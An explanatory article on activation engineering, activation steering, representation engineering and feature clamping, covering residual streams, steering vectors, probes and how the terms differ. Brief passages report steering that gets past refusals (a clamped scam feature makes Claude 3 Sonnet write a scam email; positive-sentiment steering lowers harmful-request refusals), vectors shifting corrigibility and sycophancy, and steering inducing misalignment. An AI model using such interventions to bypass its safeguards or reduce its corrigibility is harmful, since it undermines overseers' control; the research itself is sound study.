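# What activation engineering, activation steering, representation engineering and feature clamping mean, and how they differ

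## Activations, directions and a small worked example

Activation engineering, activation steering, representation engineering and feature clamping are names for methods that work on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Some of these methods only read the numbers, to infer what the model represents at that point, while others change them so that the model produces different text. Authors often treat the names as synonyms. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives representation engineering as another name for activation engineering. Other authors distinguish the two, and methods that share a name can differ in what they do to the model. Understanding the differences takes some knowledge of how a language model turns text into a prediction, and a little geometry.

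### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Braun describes in five steps how they turn text into a prediction.

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an ID number. "Cat" might become 1777.
2. The model looks up each ID in a table and retrieves a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It also adds information about the token's position in the text.
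3. The vectors pass through the layers one after another. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at other positions, and the length of the list stays the same throughout.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
5. A sampling rule selects one token, perhaps "sleeps". The program appends it to the text and the process starts again.

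A forward pass is one run of the network from the token IDs to the probabilities. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position during that run. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It has 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used for some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 960 activations even if we count only one per layer and position.

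The name "residual stream" refers to the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation of one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

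h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Both lines are additions. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This is why researchers so often intervene in the residual stream. A vector they add halfway up the stack has the same form as one added by a layer, and all the later layers take it as part of their input.

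A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, about 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2-XL. They are the same for every prompt, while the activations are computed on each forward pass and depend on the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and prompting changes the text. To change the activations directly, a researcher runs the forward pass up to a chosen layer, alters the vector at one or more token positions, and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered version. The weights stay frozen, meaning they aren't updated, so switching the alteration off restores the original model for the next prompt.

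Although the residual stream is a sum, a vector added to it may not reach the output intact. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, shows why. Suppose that someone adds a vector v after layer 10. Layer 11 now receives a different input, and because its MLP and its rescaling step are non-linear, it adds something different from what it would have added before. The same happens in each later layer, and attention also carries the change to later token positions. The final state is the old one plus v plus many knock-on changes that have no simple formula, so experiments are needed to find out whether adding v has the intended effect on the text.

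### Directions and projections

Most of the methods identify a direction in activation space, where each activation is a point. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, which is the same in 1,600.

A direction is a vector of length 1, also called a unit vector, which a researcher takes to stand for a concept or a behaviour. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take

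d = (0.6, 0.8)

The squares are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, so d has length 1. Suppose that it stands for formality of tone. Take also two activations, from two different pieces of text:

x = (3, 1) and y = (1, 5)

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of an activation with a direction is the activation's projection on that direction, and it measures how far the activation extends along it:

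x · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

y · d = 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 0.6 + 4.0 = 4.6

In a drawing, a perpendicular from the point x to the line through d meets that line 2.6 units from the origin, and the perpendicular from y meets it at 4.6 units. An activation that pointed away from d would have a negative projection.

The direction needs length 1 for these numbers to be distances. The vector (3, 4) points the same way as d but is five times as long, so its dot products with x and y are 13 and 23, which are in the right order but five times too large. The vectors that researchers extract from a model vary in length, so two papers that both report a strength of 5 may have moved their activations by very different amounts.

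Every activation is the sum of a part along d and a remainder at right angles to d. The part along d is the projection multiplied by d.

| Activation | Projection on d | Part along d | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.56, 2.08) | (1.44, −1.08) |
| y = (1, 5) | 4.6 | (2.76, 3.68) | (−1.76, 1.32) |

The projection contains no information about the remainder. For example, the activation (2, 1.75) is a different point from x but also has a projection of 2.6. In GPT-2-XL, the remainder has 1,599 dimensions, which contain everything else the model represents at that position, except whatever overlaps with d.

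### The linear representation hypothesis

We can calculate that y has the larger projection on d, but we need an assumption to conclude that the model represents y's text as more formal. Most of the methods rely on the same assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and the strength of a concept corresponds to the distance along its direction.

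Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) breaks the idea into two properties. The first is addition, which means that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. The second is scaling, which means that when a concept is more strongly present, its vector is longer but points the same way. The zero point may be shifted, so we can tell whether a projection of 2.6 is high or low only by comparing it with the projections of other texts at the same layer.

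The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers noticed that in the word vectors of earlier networks, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same vector separated each male word from its female counterpart. How well this pattern held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

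Researchers disagree about how much of a modern model fits the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave the standard counterexample to the strong version in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it. They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. When the researchers intervened on the circles in these two models, they found evidence that the models use them to work out the answer.

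Anthropic's interpretability team responded to this result by restating the hypothesis rather than abandoning it. Each point on a circle still defines a ray from the origin, so one can treat "Tuesday" as a direction even if "day of the week" is not one. If the representations still add and scale, most existing methods need little change. This reply seems fair for anyone who wants to detect or promote one particular day, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single direction that controls the day of the week.

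Braun calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, at least if it also requires directions to keep their meaning in every context and not interfere with each other. Directions do interfere; for example, if a second concept had the direction (1, 0), its dot product with d would be 0.6, so moving an activation one unit along d would also move it 0.6 units along the second concept's direction. Braun cites *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), where steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

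The weak version has the opposite problem of being almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues observe that its defenders can always answer that a counterexample was not among the "some", and propose testing the claim one case at a time, naming the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data. An experiment with a small model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the result can depend on the choice of concept. Researchers trained simple linear classifiers to recover the board position from the model's activations. The classifiers were right 62 to 75% of the time when they had to tell black stones from white ones, but accuracy reached 99% when they used the same activations to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's.

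Lee and colleagues also stress that being able to read a concept from an activation does not show that the model uses it to produce its output. This distinction bears directly on the four terms. To show that the model uses the concept, researchers have to intervene and observe a change in the output. A direction can therefore be good for reading but useless for control, and the projection alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

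### Three questions and four terms

We can sort the methods by asking three questions. The first is where the direction comes from. Researchers may compute it from pairs of contrasting texts, take it from a classifier, search for it by optimization, or pick it from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a small number of active directions. Each source can give a different d for the same concept.

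Methods also differ in the operation they use. Given d and an activation such as x, one can add a multiple of d, remove the part along d, or set the projection to a chosen value. Some methods build the change into the weights, so it doesn't have to be made at every forward pass. The purpose can be reading, control or both, and a researcher who only wants to read can stop after computing the projection of 2.6.

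None of the four terms answers all three questions, which is a large part of why they overlap. As working meanings:

- Activation engineering is the modification of a model's activations, usually with the weights frozen, in order to steer its output, wherever the direction comes from.
- Activation steering is changing activations during a forward pass to influence behaviour, and in narrow use, as in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), it means only adding vectors to the residual stream.
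- Representation engineering is both the reading and the control of concepts through a model's internal representations, and for Zou and colleagues it includes methods that tune the weights.
- Feature clamping is setting the value of one SAE feature, meaning one entry in the SAE's dictionary, to a chosen number whatever value the text would have produced.

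## What the four terms meant to the people who introduced them

"Activation engineering", "activation steering" and "representation engineering" were all in use by the end of 2023, and researchers at Anthropic were clamping features by May 2024. The practice is older than the names. In 2016, for example, White described a "smile vector" for an image generator, calculated by subtracting the average internal vector of faces without a smile from the average for smiling faces. Adding it to the vector for a new face made that face smile. It also made faces look less masculine, because women in the photo collection smiled more often than men, so White recommended using equal numbers of men and women in each average.

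### Steering vectors and activation engineering

In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters used "steering vector" to mean a vector that makes a language model produce one chosen sentence. They froze the weights of a small GPT-2 model and ran a separate optimization to find the vector for each sentence. The model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. The term now usually refers to a vector for a topic, tone or behaviour, which researchers hope will work on many prompts.

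Alex Turner and four colleagues coined "activation engineering" in a May 2023 blog post about GPT-2-XL. They used the term for any technique that steers a model by modifying its activations, and they offered such techniques as a complement to prompt engineering and fine-tuning. One example was their own technique, activation addition, which adds the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Another was ablating an attention head, which means deleting the output of one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part.

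The post's definition is broad enough to include clamping. Turner's group had earlier studied a network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese, and located activations that tracked the cheese. When they set one of these activations to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze. They had replaced the value the network would have computed with one they chose, as users of SAEs later did with features.

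The boundary between prompting and activation engineering is less clear. Turner and his colleagues pointed out that an ordinary prompt is a special case of activation addition. If every residual stream starts at zero, adding the prompt's vectors before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, is the same as running the prompt. They still treated prompting as a separate approach, and almost everyone since has done the same.

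The post grew into a paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which contains two definitions of activation engineering. The abstract defines it as modifying activations at inference time, while the model is running rather than training, to change the model's behaviour predictably. The review of related work defines it more narrowly, as creating vectors that change the output text when added to the forward passes of a frozen model. Ablating an attention head, which the post had given as a plain example, doesn't fit the narrower definition because it adds nothing. Turner and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, partly because of its purpose. They write that it "can also be seen as activation engineering", but that researchers mostly use it to interpret models rather than to steer them.

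Turner and colleagues also applied the new name to older work, crediting Subramani, Suresh and Peters, and Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), with pioneering activation engineering. They named the 2020 Plug and Play Language Model as a precursor. It used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a chosen attribute.

They placed their method among earlier ways of controlling a language model, which they sorted by whether each changes the weights, the prompt, the activations, or the procedure that selects the next token. They then made a table that classifies steering vectors by source and by whether they change weights or activations. One source is the difference that fine-tuning makes, which Ilharco and colleagues had used to edit weights. For that source, the table's entry under activations is "N/A".

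Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) have since filled that gap with *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tune a copy of a model on a narrow task, run the original and the copy on the same prompts, and average the differences between their activations. They then add this average to the original model's activations, leaving its weights unchanged, and call the method activation steering.

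Turner and colleagues later retitled their paper *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, replacing the name of their method with the name of the whole family of methods. This may have encouraged readers to treat the method and the family as the same thing.

The origin of "activation steering" is less clear, and the term does not seem to have started with a formal definition. In 2023 it was already interchangeable with "activation engineering". Nina Rimsky wrote three posts that year on changing a model's behaviour through its activations, two with "activation steering" in the title and one with "activation engineering".

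### Representation engineering

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the term representation engineering, or RepE, for an area they saw as already emerging. They defined it as an approach to transparency, the effort to make AI systems understandable. RepE's basic unit of analysis is the representation, which here means a pattern of activity across many neurons. The approach aims both to understand and to control how a network represents high-level concepts such as honesty or power-seeking.

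The paper divides RepE into reading and control. To read a concept, the researchers record activations on specially designed prompts and fit a simple linear model to them, without altering the network. They call this procedure linear artificial tomography. They tried it on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat got 29.9% right when they took the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. They then chose answers by their projection on a truthfulness direction instead, and accuracy rose to between 65.9% and 69.8% without any steering, depending on the examples they had used to find the direction.

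Control means changing the representations. The paper lists several ways to do so, including adding a vector to an activation and removing the part of an activation that lies along a vector. It also introduces LoRRA, which trains small extra weight matrices to produce the desired shift. Developers can then merge these matrices into the model, so that it needs no intervention while it runs.

Reading and control are less separate than the division suggests. Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of experiment for judging whether a reading is correct. Three of them change the network's activity, by stimulating or suppressing it, removing it, or removing it and then restoring it. The fourth measures how well the reading predicts the concept, without changing the activity.

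Zou and colleagues distinguished their work from Turner's. They described activation engineering as applying activation vectors to frozen models, and said RepE would draw on both reading and control experiments and include methods that tune the weights.

This is a fair account of the narrow definition in Turner's paper, but not of the broad one in the post. It may also understate how much Turner's group wanted to learn about the model, since they argued in the post that steering successfully with a direction is better evidence that the model uses it than finding it with a probe. Still, they didn't count a study that only observes activations as activation engineering, while for Zou and colleagues such a study is half of the subject. Without the reading and the weight tuning, RepE would be very close to activation engineering. Many later authors dropped both, which is probably the main reason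 the terms became synonyms.

### Representations against circuits

Zou and colleagues put more effort into distinguishing RepE from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network from its parts. Researchers in that field look for circuits, which are groups of connected neurons or features that carry out a particular computation. One well-known circuit in a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

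Zou and colleagues borrow their contrast from neuroscience. On what they call the Sherringtonian view, thinking is the product of connections between individual neurons, so one explains it by tracing those connections. On the Hopfieldian view, thinking takes place in patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which one can study without knowing how the neurons are connected. They associate mechanistic interpretability, which they call bottom-up, with the Sherringtonian view, and RepE, which they call top-down, with the Hopfieldian view.

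They preferred the top-down approach partly because finding circuits took a great deal of manual work. They also doubted that circuits could ever explain a whole network, because experiments had shown that certain image-recognition networks keep working without entire layers, and that language models are similarly robust. Finally, they argued that complex systems have properties that their parts lack, and that low-level mechanisms are poor targets for control because changing them tends to have diffuse and unexpected effects.

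The argument from removed layers seems weaker than they claim. They call the results incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, but a network with several circuits for the same job could also keep working after losing one. Their practical point about manual effort was stronger at the time and does not depend on any theory of how networks compute.

Zou and colleagues wrote that research should proceed both top-down and bottom-up, and that RepE and mechanistic interpretability could overlap. They did not want to replace mechanistic interpretability, but they insisted that RepE is "not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry".

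Later authors disagree about whether RepE is a rival to mechanistic interpretability or part of it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original contrast, in which RepE looks at activity across the whole population of neurons instead of breaking the network into units. But Barez and colleagues include a section on representation engineering and steering in their 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability. One reason they give is that steering can test whether a model uses what a probe detects.

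Braun traces steering vectors partly to experiments in mechanistic interpretability, including one by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on an Othello-playing model. They changed the moves the model predicted by adding or subtracting the directions that linear probes had found for the state of the board. Activation engineers perform the same operation.

### Clamping came from the mechanistic side

In mechanistic interpretability, circuit diagrams made of neurons can be hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover those directions. Anthropic's interpretability team first showed that they worked on a one-layer transformer, at about the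 time Zou and colleagues published their paper. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used "clamping" to mean holding a feature at a chosen value, usually stated as a multiple of the feature's highest observed value. The paper's examples included features for the Golden Gate Bridge and scam emails. Claude 3 Sonnet normally declined to write an email asking a stranger for money, but with the scam feature clamped to ten times its observed maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000 and promising to repay it with interest.

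These experiments tested whether the team had interpreted the features correctly. If they had, turning a feature up should produce the matching behaviour. Templeton and colleagues say they wanted to establish such effects "rather than improving steering performance as an end in itself". They did not rigorously compare their features with other ways of steering.

SAE features don't fit neatly into the contrast that Zou and colleagues drew between representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability. The features came out of the search for better parts to analyze, and Zou and colleagues describe circuits in terms of connections between "individual neurons or features", which puts features on the mechanistic side. Yet a feature's direction runs across the whole residual stream, just like a direction from a pair of contrasting prompts, so feature clamping and representation engineering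 can't be distinguished by geometry. The more useful difference is that Zou and colleagues chose a concept and looked for its direction, whereas an SAE produces millions of directions that someone has to interpret afterwards.

Templeton and colleagues define activation steering as a family of techniques that modify a model's activations during a forward pass to influence what it does next, and they regard their own work as part of that family. The modifications can be derived from example texts, for instance with a probe, or from SAE features. The family also includes concept scrubbing, which alters activations to suppress a concept. Templeton and colleagues mention RepE only as an agenda under which others had explored related ideas. Under their definition, feature clamping can correctly be called "steering".

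### How usage diverged

By 2025 there was enough work for surveys, and two of them defined RepE differently. Both presented themselves as the first of their kind. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, collected information from more than 130 papers. They define RepE as manipulating a model's representations in order to control its behaviour with regard to a concept, and they express this as two functions:

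Identification(model, texts) → concept operator

Control(steering function, concept operator, model, new input) → steered output

The concept operator is whatever object represents the concept. In the worked example, it would be the formality direction d = (0.6, 0.8), found by comparing formal texts with informal ones. The steering function then uses d to change the activations or the weights, which should make the model's output more formal. Zou and colleagues would count a researcher who only computes projections on d as doing RepE, but Wehner and colleagues would not.

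Bartoszcze and colleagues stay closer to the original meaning of RepE. They describe it as reading followed by control, and list both linear probes and activation steering among its techniques. They also tie it to contrasting inputs, which they use to find how the network represents a concept. An SAE doesn't need such contrasts, so it is unclear whether SAE features fit their definition. Wehner and colleagues explicitly include SAE features in theirs.

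Wehner and colleagues note that other authors use "activation engineering" or "activation steering" for what they call "representation engineering" (RepE). They chose their term because representations can also be controlled through the weights, and a name with "activation" in it would hide this. Elsewhere in the survey, however, they treat activation steering as only one part of RepE, writing that they cover weight changes and other methods "in addition to Activation Steering".

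They also require a method to act on the model's intermediate representations without replacing them entirely. This excludes soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the input, and methods that only influence the choice of the next token. It also excludes activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites activations from one run with those from another. Clamping meets the requirement because it replaces the value of one feature and leaves the rest of the activation in place.

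Papers from 2026 follow at least three conventions. Some authors use the terms as synonyms. *ASA* (2026), which is about AI agents that call software tools, says that representation engineering and activation steering both guide behaviour by intervening on activations, without retraining. *PILOT* (2026), a paper on planning, describes RepE as aiming to control behaviour by editing activations. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) similarly describes RepE as editing the residual stream. This is a little odd, because the paper compares the layers where a probe reads a concept best with the layers where steering works best. It therefore studies both halves of what Zou and colleagues called RepE, but uses the name only for steering.

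Other authors treat some of the terms as subcategories of others. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) lists activation steering under activation engineering, along with a conditional version that steers only when the model is in certain states. Braun treats activation engineering and representation engineering as the same field, with steering methods as a family within it and steering vectors as a family of steering methods.

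A third group reserves "activation steering" for adding a vector. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, keep both halves of RepE, which they say provides tools for analysing a model's states and for intervening on its behaviour. For activation steering they give only one formula:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one position, v is the steering direction and α is the strength. Cao and colleagues likewise define activation steering as injecting steering vectors into activations. Ablation doesn't strictly fit the formula if α is the same for every activation, because removing formality from the two activations in the worked example requires subtracting 2.6 times d from x but 4.6 times d from y.

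The table sets the definitions side by side. "Open" means that the definition leaves the point unsettled.

| Source | Term | Reading alone | Weight changes | Ablation | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post on GPT-2-XL | Activation engineering | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Turner and colleagues | Activation engineering | No | No | Borderline | Open |
| Zou and colleagues | Representation engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
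| Templeton and colleagues | Activation steering | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wehner and colleagues | Representation engineering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bartoszcze and colleagues | Representation engineering | Yes | Open | Yes | Open |
| Braun | Activation engineering, representation engineering | Open | No | Yes | Yes |
| *ASA* | Representation engineering, activation steering | No | No | Open | Open |
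| Du and colleagues | Activation steering | No | No | No | Open |
| Cao and colleagues | Activation steering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Barez and colleagues | Representation engineering | No | No | Open | Open |

Some of these entries are inferred from general definitions rather than explicit statements. For example, Wehner and colleagues allow any steering function that uses the concept operator, and Braun allows any learned transformation of the activations, so both definitions include ablation. The entry for SAE features under Cao and colleagues is based on their discussion of earlier safety tests, where they treat interventions with these features as activation steering.

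The definitions contradict each other most clearly on whether RepE can include changing a model's weights. Barez and colleagues write that RepE alters activations "rather than via model weight modification". Wehner and colleagues chose the name because it allows for weight changes, and Zou and colleagues listed weight tuning as one of the differences between RepE and activation engineering. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, LoRRA is not representation engineering, although it comes from the paper that introduced the term.

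## Vectors from contrast pairs and probes

The most common way to find a direction is to run a model on selected texts, record the activations, and calculate the direction from them. Methods differ in how many texts they use and how they compare the activations, and they can produce quite different directions from the same data.

### One pair of prompts

Activation addition, or ActAdd, needs only two short prompts. The procedure of Turner and colleagues has five steps.

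1. Choose a prompt that has the property, such as "weddings", and one that lacks it, such as a blank space.
2. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the activations for the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token.

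The result is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position. The difference at the first position is always zero, because GPT-2-XL's input always starts with the same special token, and that token's activation doesn't depend on the tokens after it.

The wedding vector was an early demonstration that this could work. Without steering, about 2% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6, the best layer they tried, more than 90% did. The result was striking in 2023, but GPT-2-XL was already an old model, and a topic is probably easier to insert than a trait such as honesty.

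The choice of the second prompt matters a great deal. In one failed attempt, Turner and colleagues used "Love" without an opposite, and GPT-2-XL still continued "I hate you because" with insults. Much of the activation for "Love" has nothing to do with love, such as the fact that the prompt is a single English word. The activation for "Hate" shares most of this unrelated content, so subtracting it works better. Turner and colleagues found good pairs by trial and error, often within minutes. Some pairs that worked on GPT-2-XL, including "Anger" and "Calm", failed on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

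### Averages over many pairs

A vector from a single pair also reflects any other differences between the two prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) reduces this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or change). Many papers cite the method as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because the conference version gives the first author's surname as Rimsky.

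The pairs come from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers (A) yes and (B) no. The researchers make two copies of the question, end one with "A" and the other with "B", and record the residual stream at the letter. If N is the number of questions and a(q, c) is the activation at the letter c after question q, the vector is

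v = (1/N) × the sum over all questions of [a(q, letter showing the behaviour) − a(q, other letter)]

The two copies differ in one token, so whatever the model represents about the question alone cancels out. A single letter can represent a behaviour because the model has already processed both answers when it reaches the letter, which commits it to one of them. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue from the letter, it usually justified that answer. After a sycophantic answer, for instance, it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally have disagreed.

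On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering had less effect on sycophancy. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, and it fell slightly both with the vector added (0.60) and with it subtracted (0.56).

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so "mean difference", "difference in means" and "mass-mean" all refer to the same vector. Matching the texts in pairs therefore doesn't change the formula, and helps only by producing better-balanced texts. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls difference in means the most established method for constructing steering vectors.

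### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues designed linear artificial tomography (LAT) to read concepts from a model's activations, and it can work without labels. They place each text in a template about the concept. For happiness, the text goes between "Consider the amount of happiness in the following" and "The amount of happiness is". They usually record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. In one of their tests, accuracy fell sharply when they gave the model the texts without the template.

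They then pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, rescale the differences to a common length, and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. Zou and colleagues use this component as the concept's direction and call it a reading vector.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average from the data. If every difference runs from an informal text to a formal one, the average difference is what the researcher is looking for, and PCA discards it. When Zou and colleagues know which text in each pair is which, they avoid this by multiplying the i-th difference by (−1)^i, which reverses every other one. The average is then close to zero, and the shift between the two kinds of text shows up as variation. When they pair unlabelled texts at random, the order within each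 pair is random too, so the signs already vary.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reversing half of its 4,000 pairs of slow and fast reasoning in the same way. The *EasySteer* (2025) software package has an option that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves two vectors of equal length pointing in opposite directions, so it has the same effect as reversing half the differences. A principal component can point either way, so all these methods need some labelled examples to decide which direction means "more".

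LAT treats functions, such as honesty, differently from concepts. Zou and colleagues tell a chat model to pretend to be either an honest person or a dishonest one, and add the same statement after each instruction. They record an activation after every token of the statement, because the model has to stay honest or dishonest throughout.

A reading vector is the same for every input. Zou and colleagues also computed a new "contrast vector" for each input, by running it once with a truthful instruction and once with an untruthful one and taking the difference between the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat scored 31.0% without steering, 34.1% with a fixed reading vector and 47.9% with contrast vectors. However, contrast vectors require more than three times as much computation whenever the model runs.

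### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

probability that the text has the property = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The activations with a probability of one half form a boundary, and w is at right angles to it, pointing towards the positive examples. Dividing w by its length gives a direction.

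Researchers can also use probes to choose where to intervene. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of a LLaMA model to distinguish true answers from false ones. To make the model answer more truthfully, they then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes while it generated text.

They then compared several directions for shifting the heads. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the model got 30.5 without intervention, 34.8 when they shifted the heads along the probes' weights, and 42.3 when they used the difference in means. The usual form of ITI therefore uses probes to choose the heads and the difference in means to supply the vectors.

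Because the probes are used only to choose heads, they can be more complicated classifiers. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the logistic probes with small neural networks to improve that choice. Such a network has no single weight vector that could serve as a direction, so the method still computes its vectors from average activations.

### Three directions from the same data

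The methods can disagree even with unlimited data and no mistakes, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the average activation of the positive texts minus that of the negative texts is (2, 1). Within each class, the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 4 on the first axis, variance 1 on the second, and no correlation between the axes.

The difference in means is (2, 1), whatever the variances.

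A linear discriminant is the direction that best separates the two classes. In this example we find it by dividing each entry of the mean difference by the variance on that axis:

(2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)

The first axis has the larger difference but also much more noise, so the discriminant gives it less weight. If the classes are Gaussian with equal variances, a logistic probe approaches the discriminant's direction as the amount of data grows. In practice, the probe's direction also depends on the training settings. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales every axis to the same variance and penalizes large weights. A very strong penalty moves the probe's direction towards the difference in means, measured on the rescaled axes.

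We can compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For these two directions it is

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √1.25) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

For LAT, suppose that each pair contains one positive and one negative text with nothing else in common. Both members vary independently, so the variances of their difference are twice as large, 8 and 2. After we reverse half the differences, the mean difference adds 2² = 4 to the first variance, 1² = 1 to the second, and 2 × 1 = 2 to the covariance. The matrix that PCA works on is

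| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 12 | 2 |
| Second axis | 2 | 3 |

and its first principal component is about (1, 0.21). (This leaves out the step in which LAT rescales each difference.) The component lies close to the first axis mainly because that is where the noise is. If we didn't reverse any differences, PCA would return (1, 0), which is the direction of the noise alone. If we paired texts at random without labels, half the pairs would come from a single class and the component would be about (1, 0.13). But with perfectly matched pairs, every difference would be (2, 1) or its reverse, and PCA would agree exactly with the difference in means.

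The next table shows how well each direction separates equal numbers of positive and negative texts, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. The last column shows how close the negative average can get to the positive one when we add a vector along that direction at the best strength.

| Direction | Distance between class averages along it | Standard deviation along it | Correctly classified | Remaining distance after the best shift |
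|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.84 | 73% | 0 |
| Linear discriminant, (0.5, 1) | 1.79 | 1.26 | 76% | 1.34 |
| Principal component, (1, 0.21) | 2.16 | 1.97 | 71% | 0.56 |

The discriminant is therefore best for reading the concept from activations, at least on texts like those in the training data, and the difference in means is best for moving typical negative activations to where the positive ones are. The principal component is worse at both here, and is most useful when labels are scarce or when the pairs match so closely that little besides the concept varies.

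The difference in means points in the direction along which the averages of the two classes are farthest apart. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a neural network that simulates particle-physics data, describes it this way. *Selective Steering* says this direction "maximally separates the two classes", which is true only of the distance between their averages. The discriminant classifies more activations correctly, although the averages are closer together along it.

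*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, points out that a classifier's weights filter a signal rather than represent it. The discriminant's small first entry therefore doesn't mean that the concept is mostly on the second axis. In our example, multiplying the weights by the variances undoes the filtering and gives (0.5 × 4, 1 × 1) = (2, 1), which is larger on the first axis.

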